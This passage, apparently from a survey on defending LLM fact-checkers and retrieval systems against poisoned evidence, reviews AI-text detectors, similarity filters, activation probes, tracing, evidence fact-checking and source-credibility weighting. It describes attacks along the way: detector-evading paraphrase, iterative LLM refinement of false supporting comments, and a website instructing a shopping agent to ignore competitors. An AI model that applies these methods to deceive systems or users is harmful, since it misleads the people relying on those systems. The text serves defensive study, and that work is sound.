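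Binoculars, a method from Hans and colleagues, makes a similar correction with two closely related LLMs. It divides the text's log-perplexity, which measures how unlikely the actual tokens are on average under one model, by the cross-perplexity, which measures how unlikely one model's predicted tokens are on average under the other. A low ratio suggests that a machine wrote the text. The capybara text had a high perplexity, but its ratio was 0.73, well below the threshold of 0.901.

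A trained detector is a text classifier. Developers train an encoder model such as RoBERTa on texts labelled as human-written or machine-written. The model can learn to use any feature that separates the two groups, such as punctuation or favourite phrases, including features that separate them only in the training set. OpenAI's larger RoBERTa detector, built to recognise GPT-2 text, had an average AUC of 0.56 on GPT-4 text in Bao and colleagues' tests, compared with 0.91 for Fast-DetectGPT.

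### Why short comments are hard

Suppose an LLM's tokens score 0.2 above the average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 per token. Over $n$ tokens, the total excess is $0.2n$ and its standard deviation is $0.8\sqrt{n}$. The passage's score is the ratio of the two, $0.25\sqrt{n}$, which is 3 for a 144-token passage but only 1 for a 16-token comment. If human scores vary around zero with a standard deviation of one, roughly one honest comment in six would score at least as high as that short comment.

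In *How Short Is Too Short?*, Janga and Zhan (2026) measured how text length affects detection, using encyclopaedia entries, news, product reviews and versions of them written by two open-weight LLMs. The middle column of the table shows how much machine text Binoculars caught with a separate threshold for each length, chosen to aim for 5% false alarms. The last column shows the false alarms from a single threshold set on 200-token texts.

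| Length in tokens | Machine text caught (%) | False alarms with the 200-token threshold (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.5 | 29.4 |
| 20 | 13.0 | 24.0 |
| 30 | 15.7 | 21.9 |
| 50 | 21.6 | 16.7 |
| 100 | 29.3 | 19.1 |
| 200 | 59.1 | 6.8 |

At ten tokens, Binoculars caught about a tenth of the machine-written texts, while flagging texts at random would have caught a twentieth. False alarms rose because scores vary more on short texts, so more human texts cross a fixed threshold by chance. On a simpler detector that uses only average log-probability, short human texts scored lower than long ones. With the 200-token threshold, its false alarms therefore fell to 1.0% at ten tokens, but it missed more machine text.

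Janga and Zhan also derive the length a detector needs:

$$n_{\min} = \frac{(a\,s_H + b\,s_M)^2}{\rho\,(m_M - m_H)^2}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are standard normal quantiles. The permitted false-alarm rate sets $a$ (1.64 for 5%), and the share of machine text to catch sets $b$ (0.84 for 80%). Human and machine tokens have average scores $m_H$ and $m_M$ with standard deviations $s_H$ and $s_M$, and $\rho$ corrects for dependence between neighbouring tokens. Halving the gap between the averages quadruples the required length. The log-probability detector would need about 1,100 tokens to catch 80% of machine text at a 5% false-alarm rate, far more than most comments contain.

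They propose returning no verdict at text lengths where the detector catches too little machine-written text. If the minimum were 50%, only Binoculars at 200 tokens would have given verdicts. This protects honest writers, but a comment filter that gives no verdict leaves the comment in place, so an attacker could avoid it by keeping comments short.

Trained detectors often do better than untrained ones on short text. *SPADE* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.982 for its trained detector on text cut to 75 tokens, compared with 0.787 for both Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT. *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025) shortened essays from about 300 words to 50 and found that the performance of a trained RoBERTa detector dropped the least, although it still performed poorly on very short ones.

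Trained detectors have a smaller advantage over zero-shot detectors when the text comes from a new source. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) had LLMs imitate individual Reddit and Telegram users, whose real messages averaged 156 characters. Zero-shot detectors reached AUCs of 0.65 to 0.68 on the imitations, while encoder models trained on the same kind of data reached 0.96 to 0.97. On posts by actual bots from an earlier Twitter dataset, the trained models fell to 0.71 to 0.72, still above the zero-shot detectors' 0.54 to 0.59.

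Results for the same detector can also conflict. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of unaltered human texts. When they cut texts to 50 words, the share of machine-written texts that Fast-DetectGPT caught fell from 72% to 32%, but Binoculars remained stable, unlike in Janga and Zhan's tests. The two experiments used different generators and types of text, and either difference could explain the conflict. RADAR, a trained detector, seemed to improve on short texts, but it also flagged 61% of the human ones. A platform would therefore have to test a detector on the platform's own comments before relying on it.

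### A limit on every detector

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit that applies to any detector. It depends on the total variation distance (TV), which measures how far apart human and machine writing are. If a person writes text $x$ with probability $H(x)$ and an LLM writes it with probability $M(x)$, then

$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x \lvert M(x) - H(x) \rvert.$$

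The total variation distance (TV) between human and LLM writing is 0 when people and the LLM write every text equally often, and 1 when no text could come from both. If people use three comment styles 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and an LLM uses them 20%, 30% and 50% of the time, the differences are 30, 0 and 30 percentage points. TV is half their sum, or 0.3.

A detector's catch rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most TV. In the three-style example, a detector that flags 5% of human comments can catch at most 35% of the machine-written ones. Applying this limit at every false-alarm rate, and taking the area under the resulting curve, gives the bound

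$$\mathrm{AUC} \le \frac{1}{2} + \mathrm{TV} - \frac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2}.$$

For a TV of 0.3, the best possible AUC is $0.5 + 0.3 - 0.045 = 0.755$.

Sadasivan and colleagues expect the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine-written text to shrink as LLMs improve, which would make detection harder. Their evidence is limited. They estimated that text from larger versions of GPT-2 was closer to human writing than text from smaller ones, but there are too many possible texts to estimate TV directly, so they first had to sort all tokens into five groups.

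The bound also gives the minimum TV needed to reach a given AUC. *SPADE* reports an AUC of 0.982, which requires a TV of at least 0.81. Ordinary LLM output can therefore differ greatly from human writing even at 75 tokens, though zero-shot detectors miss much of the difference.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, reply that detection can still work when TV for one text is low, if the defender has more text from the same source. If the two kinds of writing differ at all, TV for a collection of independent samples approaches 1 as the collection grows. The number of samples needed for a given AUC grows roughly with $1/\mathrm{TV}^2$, so if TV for one text is a third as large, the defender needs about nine times as many samples. In the three-style example, TV rises from 0.30 for one comment to 0.39 for two, and exceeds 0.96 for fifty.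 Longer texts help for the same reason.

In one experiment, giving a simple classifier two texts from the same source instead of one raised its AUC from 0.73 to 0.97. Real posts by one author share topics and habits, which makes them less independent than this theory assumes, so a defender would need more of them.

Scoring several texts together helps an evidence filter when the defender knows they come from the same source, such as a website with 200 articles or an account with a long history. Trokhymovych and colleagues, for example, average the scores of all messages from an account. If an attacker posts each endorsement of the water rumour from a new account, the defender has only one short text per account to score.

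### Imitation and rewording

Attackers can also make machine-written text more like human writing. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, generated 505,159 posts on eleven controversial topics, using both standard LLMs and LLMs fine-tuned on real tweets. Under ideal conditions, a RoBERTa detector identified posts from the standard models with up to 99% accuracy. It did much worse on posts from the fine-tuned models, even when trained on examples of their output, and off-the-shelf detectors without access to those models performed worst.

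Training each model further cost between 3 cents and 26 dollars. Crowd workers were not a reliable substitute, since they judged posts from one of these models correctly only 54% of the time.

Rewording has less predictable effects. Shill and Nandi found that one pass through an older paraphrasing program reduced Binoculars' catch rate from 74% to 68% and Fast-DetectGPT's from 69% to 59%. But the program left traces of its own, and Binoculars' AUC rose from 0.854 to 0.935. Changing individual words cut Binoculars' catch rate to 30% but barely affected the two trained detectors. Shill and Nandi also cite a 2026 experiment by Ranganath and Ramesh, in which a paraphraser trained to evade detection reduced detectors' average catch rate to 0.1%.

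Some failures are easy to fix. Invisible characters in human-written text made one detector flag 98% of it, and removing those characters returned the rate to 1%. A filter should therefore remove invisible characters before scoring text, or it may delete honest comments that contain them.

### What a filter removes and what it leaves

If 100 of 1,000 comments are poisoned, a filter that catches 80% of the poisoned comments and wrongly flags 10% of the honest ones removes 80 poisoned and 90 honest comments. This lowers the poisoning ratio from 10% to 2.4% (20 of the remaining 830 comments), but more than half of the deleted comments are honest.

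Those rates are optimistic for short text. They require a TV of at least 0.7, even if a machine wrote every poisoned comment and people wrote all the others. With Binoculars' results on 50-token texts, the filter would remove about 22 poisoned and 44 honest comments. The remaining 934 would include 78 poisoned ones, or 8.4%.

A low ratio is only somewhat reassuring when one planted sentence can do most of the harm, as it did in Du and colleagues' experiment. The attacker can also make up for deleted comments by posting more. If they post 500, the 80% filter leaves 100 in place. In a week without an attack, the same filter deletes about 100 of every 1,000 honest comments.

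### Machine-written does not mean false

Detectors wrongly flag some honest writers more often than others, whereas the filtering example assumes that these errors are random. Hans and colleagues cite a 2023 test by Liang and colleagues in which commercial detectors wrongly flagged between 48% and 76% of English essays by non-native speakers. Many honest people also use an LLM to translate a comment or correct its grammar. Shill and Nandi report a test by Saha and Feizi in which light editing by an LLM raised the share of human-written texts flagged by one detector from 6.8% to 40.9%.

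Schuster and colleagues argued in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* (2020) that whether a machine wrote a text is a separate question from whether the text is true. They found that stylometry, the study of authorship through style, could help expose a machine posing as a human writer but could not separate honest uses of a language model from dishonest ones, because the model's style stays much the same whatever its user's purpose. If honest users adopt LLMs more widely, machine authorship becomes weaker evidence of poisoning.

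Human-written text can also be poisoned. Fact tampering, for example, leaves nearly all of a genuine article unchanged. Wei and colleagues also list an attack that inserts real users' comments chosen to mislead the classifier, and they found no defence aimed directly at it. A filter that perfectly detected machine-written text would keep those comments. It would also remove the simulated comments that some developers generate to give their classifier more evidence.

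Whether a machine wrote the text matters more when the deception is about how many people hold an opinion. Dawkins and colleagues point out that fake grassroots campaigns often express opinions that aren't false, so fact-checking would not expose them. If one person uses an LLM to post an opinion from 500 accounts, machine authorship is a useful clue that the accounts don't represent 500 people.

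### Passages that are too similar

An attacker who wants to dominate the search results usually plants several passages that support the same verdict on a claim. The embeddings of these passages, which are vectors that represent their meaning, tend to be close together even when the passages share no complete sentence. TrustRAG (Zhou et al., 2025) uses this pattern to filter retrieved passages. It sorts their embeddings into two groups with k-means clustering and discards a group whose members are suspiciously similar. An LLM then compares the remaining passages with what it learned in training.

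Suppose a search about the bottled-water rumour returns three planted recall stories, a statement from the company and a regulator's list of recalls. If the planted stories have a similarity of 0.95 with one another and the other two documents only 0.70, a filter that removes documents with a similarity above 0.90 will remove all three planted stories. It works without information about who wrote them, even though they are the majority. A filter that discarded the most unusual passage would fail here because the genuine documents are the unusual ones.

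Honest passages can be as similar to each other as planted ones, for example when three newspapers reprint the same agency report about a genuine recall. Keeping one passage from each group of similar passages would preserve the report, but it would also preserve one planted story.

An attacker trying to get past a clustering filter would plant fewer passages or vary their content more. Fact2Fiction, the attack by He and colleagues, already spreads its passages over different parts of the claim. This probably makes them harder to group, though that depends on how many appear in the same search results. A single poisoned document has no near-duplicates, and Wei and colleagues found no defence aimed directly at efficient single-document attacks.

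### Signals inside the model

Another approach is to look for signs of poisoning in the LLM's activations, the numbers its layers compute while it processes a prompt and produces an answer. Wei and colleagues describe it as an option when the text itself gives no sign of malicious evidence. In RevPRAG, which Tan and colleagues introduced in 2024, developers run an LLM on questions with clean and poisoned documents, record its activations, and train a small classifier to recognise the poisoned cases. Tan and colleagues report that it caught 98% of poisoned responses with a false-alarm rate of about 1%.

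Even with those rates, most alarms would be false if attacks were rare. If 10 of 10,000 responses were poisoned, the classifier would flag about 10 poisoned responses and 100 clean ones. That may be acceptable if an alarm only triggers a second search, but less so if it blocks the verdict. An alarm also applies to the whole response, so the defender still has to find the document responsible.

Reading activations requires access to the model's internals, which companies that sell an LLM as an online service generally don't provide. An attacker who has a copy of the same model could test different documents and keep those that produce ordinary-looking activations. A new kind of poisoning might evade the classifier even without such tests, because the classifier was trained only on other attacks. The signal may also depend partly on a conflict between the documents and what the LLM learned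 in training. If so, it would be weakest for events too recent to appear in the LLM's training data.

### Tracing a wrong verdict to its source

Tracing starts after someone notices a wrong verdict. The simplest method is to remove one document, run the classifier again and see whether the verdict changes. If the verdict on the water rumour returns to "false" only when the altered recall notice is removed, that notice is the likely cause.

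If an attacker plants several documents, removing one may change nothing because the others still support the wrong verdict. The defender then has to remove documents in combination. With five documents, there are 5 single removals, 10 pairs and 10 groups of three, and the number of combinations roughly doubles with each added document.

RAGForensics, a system that Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, avoids testing every combination of documents. It retrieves a batch, asks an LLM which documents could have caused the reported wrong answer, sets those aside and searches again, since documents further down the ranking may also be poisoned. Removing the flagged documents from the collection protects later users, but only after someone has received a wrong verdict. Wei and colleagues therefore classify such methods as mainly diagnostic.

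An attacker can make tracing harder by spreading the false claim over many documents that each contribute only a little. An attacker could also report a correct verdict as wrong, prompting the defender to delete the honest evidence behind it. Sadasivan and colleagues demonstrated a similar trick against a detector that searches a database of everything an LLM has written. They had the LLM paraphrase human-written texts, which added close matches to the database, and the detector then labelled every human original as machine-written.

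## Can evidence be fact-checked before the classifier uses it?

A defender can fact-check an item of evidence by identifying its claims and looking for independent sources that confirm or contradict them. Unlike filters for machine-written or near-identical passages, this tests whether the evidence is true. However, an attacker may have poisoned the sources that the check relies on, and a careful attacker can write evidence with almost no claims that a checker could contradict.

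### How a check works

In the bottled-water example, the attacker has put this brand's name into a genuine recall notice about another brand. A defender could check the notice in three steps:

1. An LLM splits the notice into statements that can be true or false separately: a recall took place, it concerned this brand, the regulator ordered it, and the reason was contamination.
2. For each statement, the program searches for sources other than the notice. The regulator's list of recalls confirms three of the statements but names another brand.
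3. The program keeps the notice, drops it, or passes it to the classifier with a note about the different brand name.

In *Attacks by Content*, Schlichtkrull (2025) proposes a longer version for AI agents, which are LLM programs that search and act on a user's behalf. The agent first chooses which claims to check, and at the end it explains its decision to the user.

Splitting the notice helps because three of its four statements are true, so a checker that judged it as a whole might accept it. But splitting also gives the checker more chances to make a mistake. Schlichtkrull cites 2024 results in which the best fact-checking systems verified 60–65% of real-world claims correctly. If a checker got 65% of statements right and its errors were independent, it would get all four right about 18% of the time ($0.65^4$).

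A useful check needs sources outside the set that the attacker may have altered. SAFE had none in the GPE benchmark. The sources must also be independent of the notice, because if five websites had copied the altered notice, a checker that only counted matches would rate it as well supported.

The decision in the third step is hardest when the search finds nothing either way. Someone who writes that a local shop took the water off its shelves this morning may be honest, but no public record will confirm it. Dropping every unconfirmed item discards honest reports like this one, but keeping them all encourages attackers to make claims nobody can check. The program can instead add a note that the item is unconfirmed and leave the decision to the classifier. An LLM judge can read such a note, but a small encoder model would probably need training on evidence with these notes first.

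An LLM can check retrieved evidence for consistency before a system uses it, though this takes time. Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, protected a question-answering system with two filters and such a check. Their attacker knew the design and reworded the planted passages to get past one of the filters. On a standard set of questions, the LLM check cut the attacker's success rate from 32.0% to 15.0% and raised accuracy on clean evidence by 18 percentage points. The attacker had not adapted to the LLM check, so one who did might succeed more often.

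The check added 16 to 19 seconds per question. At that speed, a program handling one post at a time would check roughly 5,000 a day. A defender can save time by checking only claims that could do serious harm, or by first searching databases of past fact-checks, which Schlichtkrull recommends because false claims often recur. Researchers usually keep existing fact-checks out of their experiments, since a claim that has just appeared may not have one yet.

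### Attacks without hidden instructions

Schlichtkrull argues that agents need fact-checking as a security measure. Research on agent security has concentrated on prompt injection, but an attacker can often get the same result with a false statement. For example, if an agent is looking for cheap airline tickets, a dishonest seller could use its website to order the agent to ignore the competition, or to falsely promise a 90% refund after three days.

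The second website contains only information, so a defence that looks for hidden commands finds none. The agent should buy there if the promise is true, but the user loses money if it is a lie. Schlichtkrull calls this an attack by content. In STEEL's results, GPT-5.4 resisted embedded instructions but not tampering, which fits this argument.

An agent needs outside evidence to judge whether a document is true, because the document's wording is a poor guide. Developers can't solve the problem by making agents harder to persuade in general, because agents search to learn things they don't know.

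Schlichtkrull gave 19 LLMs a user's task and a deceptive document and asked whether they would pass the document on to the user. The 60 scenarios covered charity, finance, healthcare, law, politics and useless products. On average, the models passed on about 88% of the documents. When the prompt also contained a short fact-check refuting the document, the average fell to 39%. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smallest models, went from 78.3% to 3.3%, but Cohere's Command R+ still passed on 76.7%.

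These figures measure how well a model uses a correct refutation that someone has already written, not how often a system would find one. Every document in the experiment was deceptive, so a model that rejected everything would have scored perfectly, and the results can't show how many honest documents the models would have rejected.

General advice to be sceptical seemed to help less than a fact-check. xAI's published instructions for Grok on X tell the model not to trust sources blindly. Without a fact-check, Grok 3 passed on 65.0% of the documents with that advice and 70.0% when Schlichtkrull removed it. With a fact-check, it passed on 23.3% with the advice and about a third without it. The differences are only three and six documents, but they suggest that sceptical advice is more useful when the model also has contrary evidence.

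### Checking the evidence behind the check

If a defender checks one web page against others, the attacker can plant some of those too. Checking them requires more pages, which may also be false, and so on. Schlichtkrull acknowledges this regress as a limitation and cites the articles that Du and colleagues planted among a fact-checker's sources. *ADMIT* (2025) describes another similar attack on fact-checkers that retrieve evidence from authoritative sources such as news outlets, and reports strong results for the attack across four benchmarks, eleven LLMs and four search models.

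An attacker can also stop the check from finding honest sources that contradict false evidence, by pushing planted pages up the search results or crowding out useful ones. Wei and colleagues found no defence in the misinformation literature aimed directly at these attacks.

Checking can still be worthwhile, because the attacker has to put effort into poisoning each additional source. The defender can also end the regress by checking against a source that the attacker can't easily reach.

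One such source is a closed corpus, a collection that only trusted editors can add to. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) argues that LLMs need such selected material even when they can reason and search the web. But a closed corpus has nothing on an event until an editor adds material about it. Faster updates reduce this delay but leave editors less time to spot a planted item. The checker also inherits the editors' mistakes and biases, which can last for years, as they did on the Croatian Wikipedia.

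Primary records, such as a court judgment or a regulator's recall list, come directly from the institution that made the decision. The program can settle the water rumour by reading the recall list on the regulator's own site, where an outsider can't easily alter it. But few comments concern matters that an institution records. Official publication may also take days, so a brand's absence from the list proves little in the first hours of a recall.

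The third option is to check evidence against the model's parametric knowledge, which an attacker can't change by publishing a web page today. Schlichtkrull cites a 2024 proposal to discard retrieved documents when the model is highly confident that they are false. But for events after its training, the model can judge only whether a report sounds plausible, and discarding implausible reports would remove some surprising but genuine news.

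All three are weakest just after an event, when a quick verdict may matter most. Fake charities exploit this because donations tend to peak right after a disaster, before reliable information about the fundraisers is available. In Schlichtkrull's experiment, the models passed along 99.5% of the charity scams when they had no fact-check. A cautious classifier could return "unconfirmed" until a trusted source covers the claim, but this would let a false rumour spread in the meantime.

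### Evidence written to survive a check

*The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well LLMs handle false evidence when they can check it only against what they learned in training. Its benchmark, MISBELIEF, contains 4,800 false claims with supporting evidence that an LLM has repeatedly revised to remove weak points. Wan also led the 2024 experiments on evidence pollution, which mostly used cruder material.

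GPT-4.1 produced the material in several roles:

1. It read a genuine news article and wrote three false claims. The easy one contained an obvious error, the medium one mixed truth with invention, and the hard one stayed close to the article but distorted it.
2. As planner, it drafted three social-media comments for each claim, which hinted that the claim was true without saying so directly.
3. As reviewer, it assessed whether each comment seemed authentic and pointed out anything doubtful.
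4. As refiner, it rewrote the comment to deal with those doubts. The reviewer and refiner repeated this for up to five rounds.

One false claim was that a solar eclipse would disrupt mobile phones across Latin America. The first draft of a supporting comment expressed only a reader's surprise. After three rounds, the comment cited a programme on Chile's national broadcaster in which local astronomers explained the risk. The share of comments that named one of five major news organisations, such as Reuters or the BBC, rose from 0.8% to 26.5% over the same rounds.

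The tested LLMs then rated each claim from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust). Wan and colleagues counted a score of 3 or lower as a correct rejection, which is lenient because 3 is the midpoint. The table shows the results for the hard claims.

| Model | Belief without evidence | With first drafts | With third-round evidence | Correct without evidence (%) | Correct with third-round evidence (%) |
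|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 1.72 | 3.91 | 95.3 | 25.6 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.39 | 2.27 | 4.07 | 84.9 | 19.6 |
| Llama3-8B | 2.00 | 1.79 | 3.39 | 90.1 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.90 | 2.02 | 3.69 | 99.6 | 25.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.56 | 2.68 | 3.85 | 95.9 | 16.8 |
| Qwen-turbo, with reasoning | 2.03 | 2.15 | 4.05 | 95.5 | 29.4 |
| Qwen-turbo, without reasoning | 2.09 | 2.23 | 3.36 | 97.9 | 55.0 |

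Crude supporting evidence had little effect and made GPT-5 slightly more sceptical. Revised evidence raised belief by an average of 93.0% across the seven LLMs (counting Qwen-turbo twice). That percentage is hard to interpret because the scale starts at 1, so a move from 1 to 2 counts as a 100% increase even though both scores express disbelief. The loss of accuracy is clearer, with GPT-5 correctly rejecting 95.3% of the hard claims without evidence but only 25.6% with it.

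A single third-round comment raised GPT-5's belief by 85.4%. Five rounds of revision also reduced GPT-5's accuracy from 96.0% to 54.4% on 250 real-world false claims from 16 existing datasets. Models were more easily misled about sport than about health, perhaps because developers train them to be especially careful with medical claims.

The evidence also changed the advice models gave. Wan and colleagues gave GPT-5 a set of 800 everyday questions related to the claims, and 29% of its recommendations changed, sometimes from waiting for confirmation to acting at once. They drew these questions from cases where the evidence had already fooled GPT-5, so the rate across all claims would probably be lower.

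### Larger models and reasoning models

Qwen-turbo's belief in false claims was 23.1% higher when it reasoned step by step than when it answered directly, although both versions started at about the same level. Wan and colleagues think a reasoning model builds on the premises it is given, so a consistent set of false premises leads it to a confident false conclusion. The scores are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it, and they come from only one model.

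Wan and colleagues also conclude that larger models can be more susceptible, because Qwen2.5-72B's final belief scores were 4.8% higher than Qwen2.5-32B's. But the larger model's scores were already higher before it saw the evidence, at 2.56 against 1.90 on hard claims, and the evidence changed them less. GPT-5's belief scores more than doubled on average but stayed below GPT-3.5-turbo's at every level of difficulty. These comparisons show that greater size or ability gave little protection, but they are weak evidence that it makes models more susceptible.

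### Hard to falsify for whom?

Wan and colleagues describe the evidence as hard to falsify, but neither the reviewer nor the tested models looked anything up. Two human experts, who were asked to avoid search engines, rated 89.5% of a sample as at least moderately credible. The evidence therefore resists checks based on memory and plausibility, but the experiment doesn't show that it would hold up against a search.

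Revision may even make some evidence easier to check. The first eclipse comment contained nothing software could look up, whereas the third named a broadcaster and a subject, so a defender could search for the broadcast. Failing to find it would be a good reason to attach a note, but it wouldn't prove the comment false, since many broadcasts have no searchable transcript.

### Warning about intent

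Wan and colleagues proposed a defence called Deceptive Intent Shielding (DIS). A second LLM, the analyst, reads the claim and an item of evidence, then explains how the evidence might change people's belief in the claim, without trying to prove the evidence false. If the evidence implies that the claim is true or seems to have a hidden purpose, the analyst adds a warning. The program puts the explanation and any warning in front of the evidence, and the classifier reads them together.

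The idea is that a forger can hide that evidence is false but can't easily hide that it supports the claim, because it must do that to be useful. In a preliminary test, GPT-5 recognised about 99% of the fabricated comments as direct or indirect support for their claims. Human experts saw at least moderate support in 90% of a sample.

The table shows belief in the hard claims with third-round evidence, before and after each analyst added its warnings.

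| Classifier | No evidence | Evidence without warnings | GPT-4.1 as analyst | GPT-5 as analyst | Qwen2.5-72B as analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 3.91 | 2.81 | 3.37 | 3.51 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.39 | 4.07 | 3.00 | 3.49 | 3.59 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.56 | 3.85 | 2.99 | 3.44 | 3.52 |
| Qwen-turbo | 2.03 | 4.05 | 2.71 | 3.36 | 3.45 |

Across all difficulty levels, GPT-4.1's warnings reduced belief by an average of 31.8%, compared with about 17% for GPT-5 and 11.0% for Qwen2.5-72B. GPT-4.1 had also written the evidence, and Wan and colleagues suggest that a model may be good at spotting the kind of deception it produces. A defender usually won't know which model an attacker used, so the results for the other two analysts are a better guide to what to expect.

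GPT-5 still believed many of the false claims after it was warned about the evidence. On hard claims, GPT-4.1's warnings raised GPT-5's accuracy from 25.6% to 64.4%, recovering 56% of the accuracy lost to the evidence. Qwen2.5-72B's warnings raised it to 40.5%, recovering 21%. GPT-5 scored 95.3% with no evidence, so deleting all of it would have worked better than any analyst's warnings. But deletion would be a poor policy outside this benchmark, because some claims there are true and some evidence is honest.

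### Would honest evidence get a warning too?

If the regulator really had recalled the water, its notice would imply that the recall claim was true, so the analyst's instructions would call for a warning, just as they do for a forged notice. The preliminary test has the same weakness, because it showed that GPT-5 could recognise support for a claim, but honest evidence also supports a true claim.

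Wan and colleagues tested DIS only on false claims. They report no false-alarm rate (the share of honest evidence that would receive a warning) in their main results or appendices. Two experts rated a sample of 200 warnings for usefulness, giving an average of 4.22 out of 5, but this doesn't show how readers would react to a warning on a genuine notice. If such a warning lowered belief by the same 31.8%, a classifier's rating of a true claim would fall from 4.5 to 3.1, barely above the midpoint.

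The effect on honest evidence could be smaller, because the analyst seems to check facts from parametric knowledge as well as identify intent. In a published example, a comment says that an X-ray of a portrait revealed Bonnie Prince Charlie dressed as a woman. The analyst warns that the claim has no credible scholarly support and that reputable sources haven't reported it. The same analyst might write only a mild note about a genuine recall. If the warnings work mainly because of this fact-checking, they will be least reliable for recent events, like any other check from memory.

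A test on true claims could settle much of this. Each set of false claims in MISBELIEF started from a genuine article, so researchers could write a true claim and honest supporting comments from each of the 1,600 articles. They could then count the warnings and measure how far belief in the true claims fell. Comparing the analyst's warnings with one fixed warning on every item would also show whether the analyst's reading of the evidence matters, or whether any warning makes a classifier more sceptical.

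Other attacks on DIS remain untested. An attacker could plant comments that deny a genuine recall, which the analyst might miss because its instructions focus on evidence that implies a claim is true. An attacker who knew about the defence could replace the reviewer with an analyst and keep rewriting each comment until the analyst gave only a mild warning.

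## Does it help to weigh evidence by the credibility of its source?

Checking every statement in a piece of evidence is slow, and it fails when there is nothing to check against. A defender can instead give more weight to evidence from publishers with a good record. In experiments, this helped a great deal when the researchers supplied correct credibility scores, and less when software estimated them.

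### Do models already consider the source?

LLMs prefer some sources to others, even without instructions. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, 2026) gave 13 open-weight LLMs conflicting information from invented sources, so that the reputations of real outlets couldn't affect the result. The models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media.

Repetition could reverse this preference, so a model that favours the regulator over an anonymous account on the water rumour might favour the anonymous account if its claim is repeated several times. Schuster's correction reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% and kept at least 72.5% of the models' original preferences.

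Developers can't find out what persuades a model just by asking it. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave LLMs controversial questions, each with one paragraph supporting "yes" and another supporting "no". They recorded which paragraph each answer agreed with, testing the paragraphs in both orders because position also affects the answer. When they asked the models directly whether a paragraph was persuasive, the replies correlated little with the paragraphs the models followed.

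### Where a credibility score comes from

The simplest source of credibility ratings is a curated list. Media Bias/Fact Check, a volunteer-run website in the United States, has reviewed almost 7,000 media organisations for political bias and factual reporting. However, *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning* (Schlichtkrull, 2024) found that the site covered only 29 of the 40 sources in one experiment, and that nine of those reports were incomplete.

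Schlichtkrull proposed filling such gaps by having an LLM write a background check on the publisher. The LLM first drafts the check from its training data. A program then searches the web for the publisher's owners, funding, political leanings and past errors, and the LLM adds the results to the draft.

With web search, GPT-3.5's background checks contained 26.1% of the facts in the human-written versions, and 22.7% without it. The automatic scoring was imperfect, since the human-written versions scored only 84.1% against themselves, but most of the facts counted as missing were actually absent. The ten checks that Schlichtkrull examined by hand omitted three failed fact-checks, which are among the most useful things to know about a source.

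Newer models don't recall much more than GPT-3.5, and only some make fewer errors. *MEDIAREF* (Nichols, Schlichtkrull and Ousidhoum, 2026) tested eight LLMs on 200 outlets, and none recalled as much as 30% of the facts, even with retrieved web pages. GPT-5-mini recalled 27.8%, about the same as GPT-3.5, but contradicted the human-written checks on 5.5% of the facts, compared with 8.1% for GPT-3.5. Four of the other models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3, made more errors than GPT-3.5.

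Incomplete background checks can still improve an LLM's answers. Schlichtkrull had GPT-4 answer questions from one document at a time, with and without a background check on the document's publisher. Eleven researchers preferred the answers written with a check in 165 of 220 comparisons and those written without one in 26. They also rated the answers written with a check as less misleading, at 1.57 versus 2.58 on a five-point scale. The test didn't measure how well GPT-4 would weigh a good source against a bad one, because it was never given both together.

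Software can also estimate credibility without information about publishers. *CrEst* (2025) scores each document by how closely it agrees in meaning with the others. Relying on agreement works if errors are independent, but Schlichtkrull cites a 2009 paper by Dong and colleagues showing that it breaks down when sources copy from one another. If an attacker plants three matching recall stories, a score based on agreement could rate them as more credible because they match, whereas a clustering filter such as TrustRAG would flag their similarity as suspicious.

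For comments, the closest equivalent to a publisher's record is the account's history, such as its age and past posts. Wei and colleagues cite work on how attackers can change an automated account's attributes to make it look more human.

### Labels that a model learns to use

The simplest way to use a credibility score is to discard evidence below a threshold, but a wrong score then removes useful evidence completely. *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (Pan, Cao and colleagues, 2024) proposes Credibility-aware Generation (CAG), which keeps every document and labels its credibility as high, medium or low.

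Labels alone did little for some models. In one test, the models answered multiple-choice questions about the news using a set of articles, three-quarters of which were fake. The labels raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 17.9% to 21.3%, still below the 25% expected from guessing. ChatGPT improved more, from 23.1% to 40.8%.

Pan and colleagues therefore trained models to use the labels:

1. A search model labels documents by how relevant they are to a question.
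2. GPT-3.5 receives the question, the labelled documents and the correct answer, and writes an explanation that takes the labels into account.
3. The developers train a smaller model to produce such explanations.

After this training, Llama 2 7B scored 44.2% on the polluted news. The same model scored 38.3% after training on similar data without labels, so much of the improvement came from training in general. Learning to use the labels helped much more on questions for which most of the documents were irrelevant or outdated, where the model scored 82.6% after training with labels and 58.9% after training without them.

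For these tests, Pan and colleagues rated each document on relevance, date and source, where applicable, and labeled it with the lowest rating. They knew which articles were fake and gave those a low source rating. The results therefore show what a model can do with correct source ratings, which a real defender wouldn't have.

Less accurate labels reduced performance. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several documents, the trained 7B model scored 62.6% when Pan and colleagues marked the passages needed for the answer as high and everything else as low, but 34.0% with a search model's labels. These labels concerned relevance, but errors in credibility ratings could plausibly cause similar losses.

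### Scaling the model's attention

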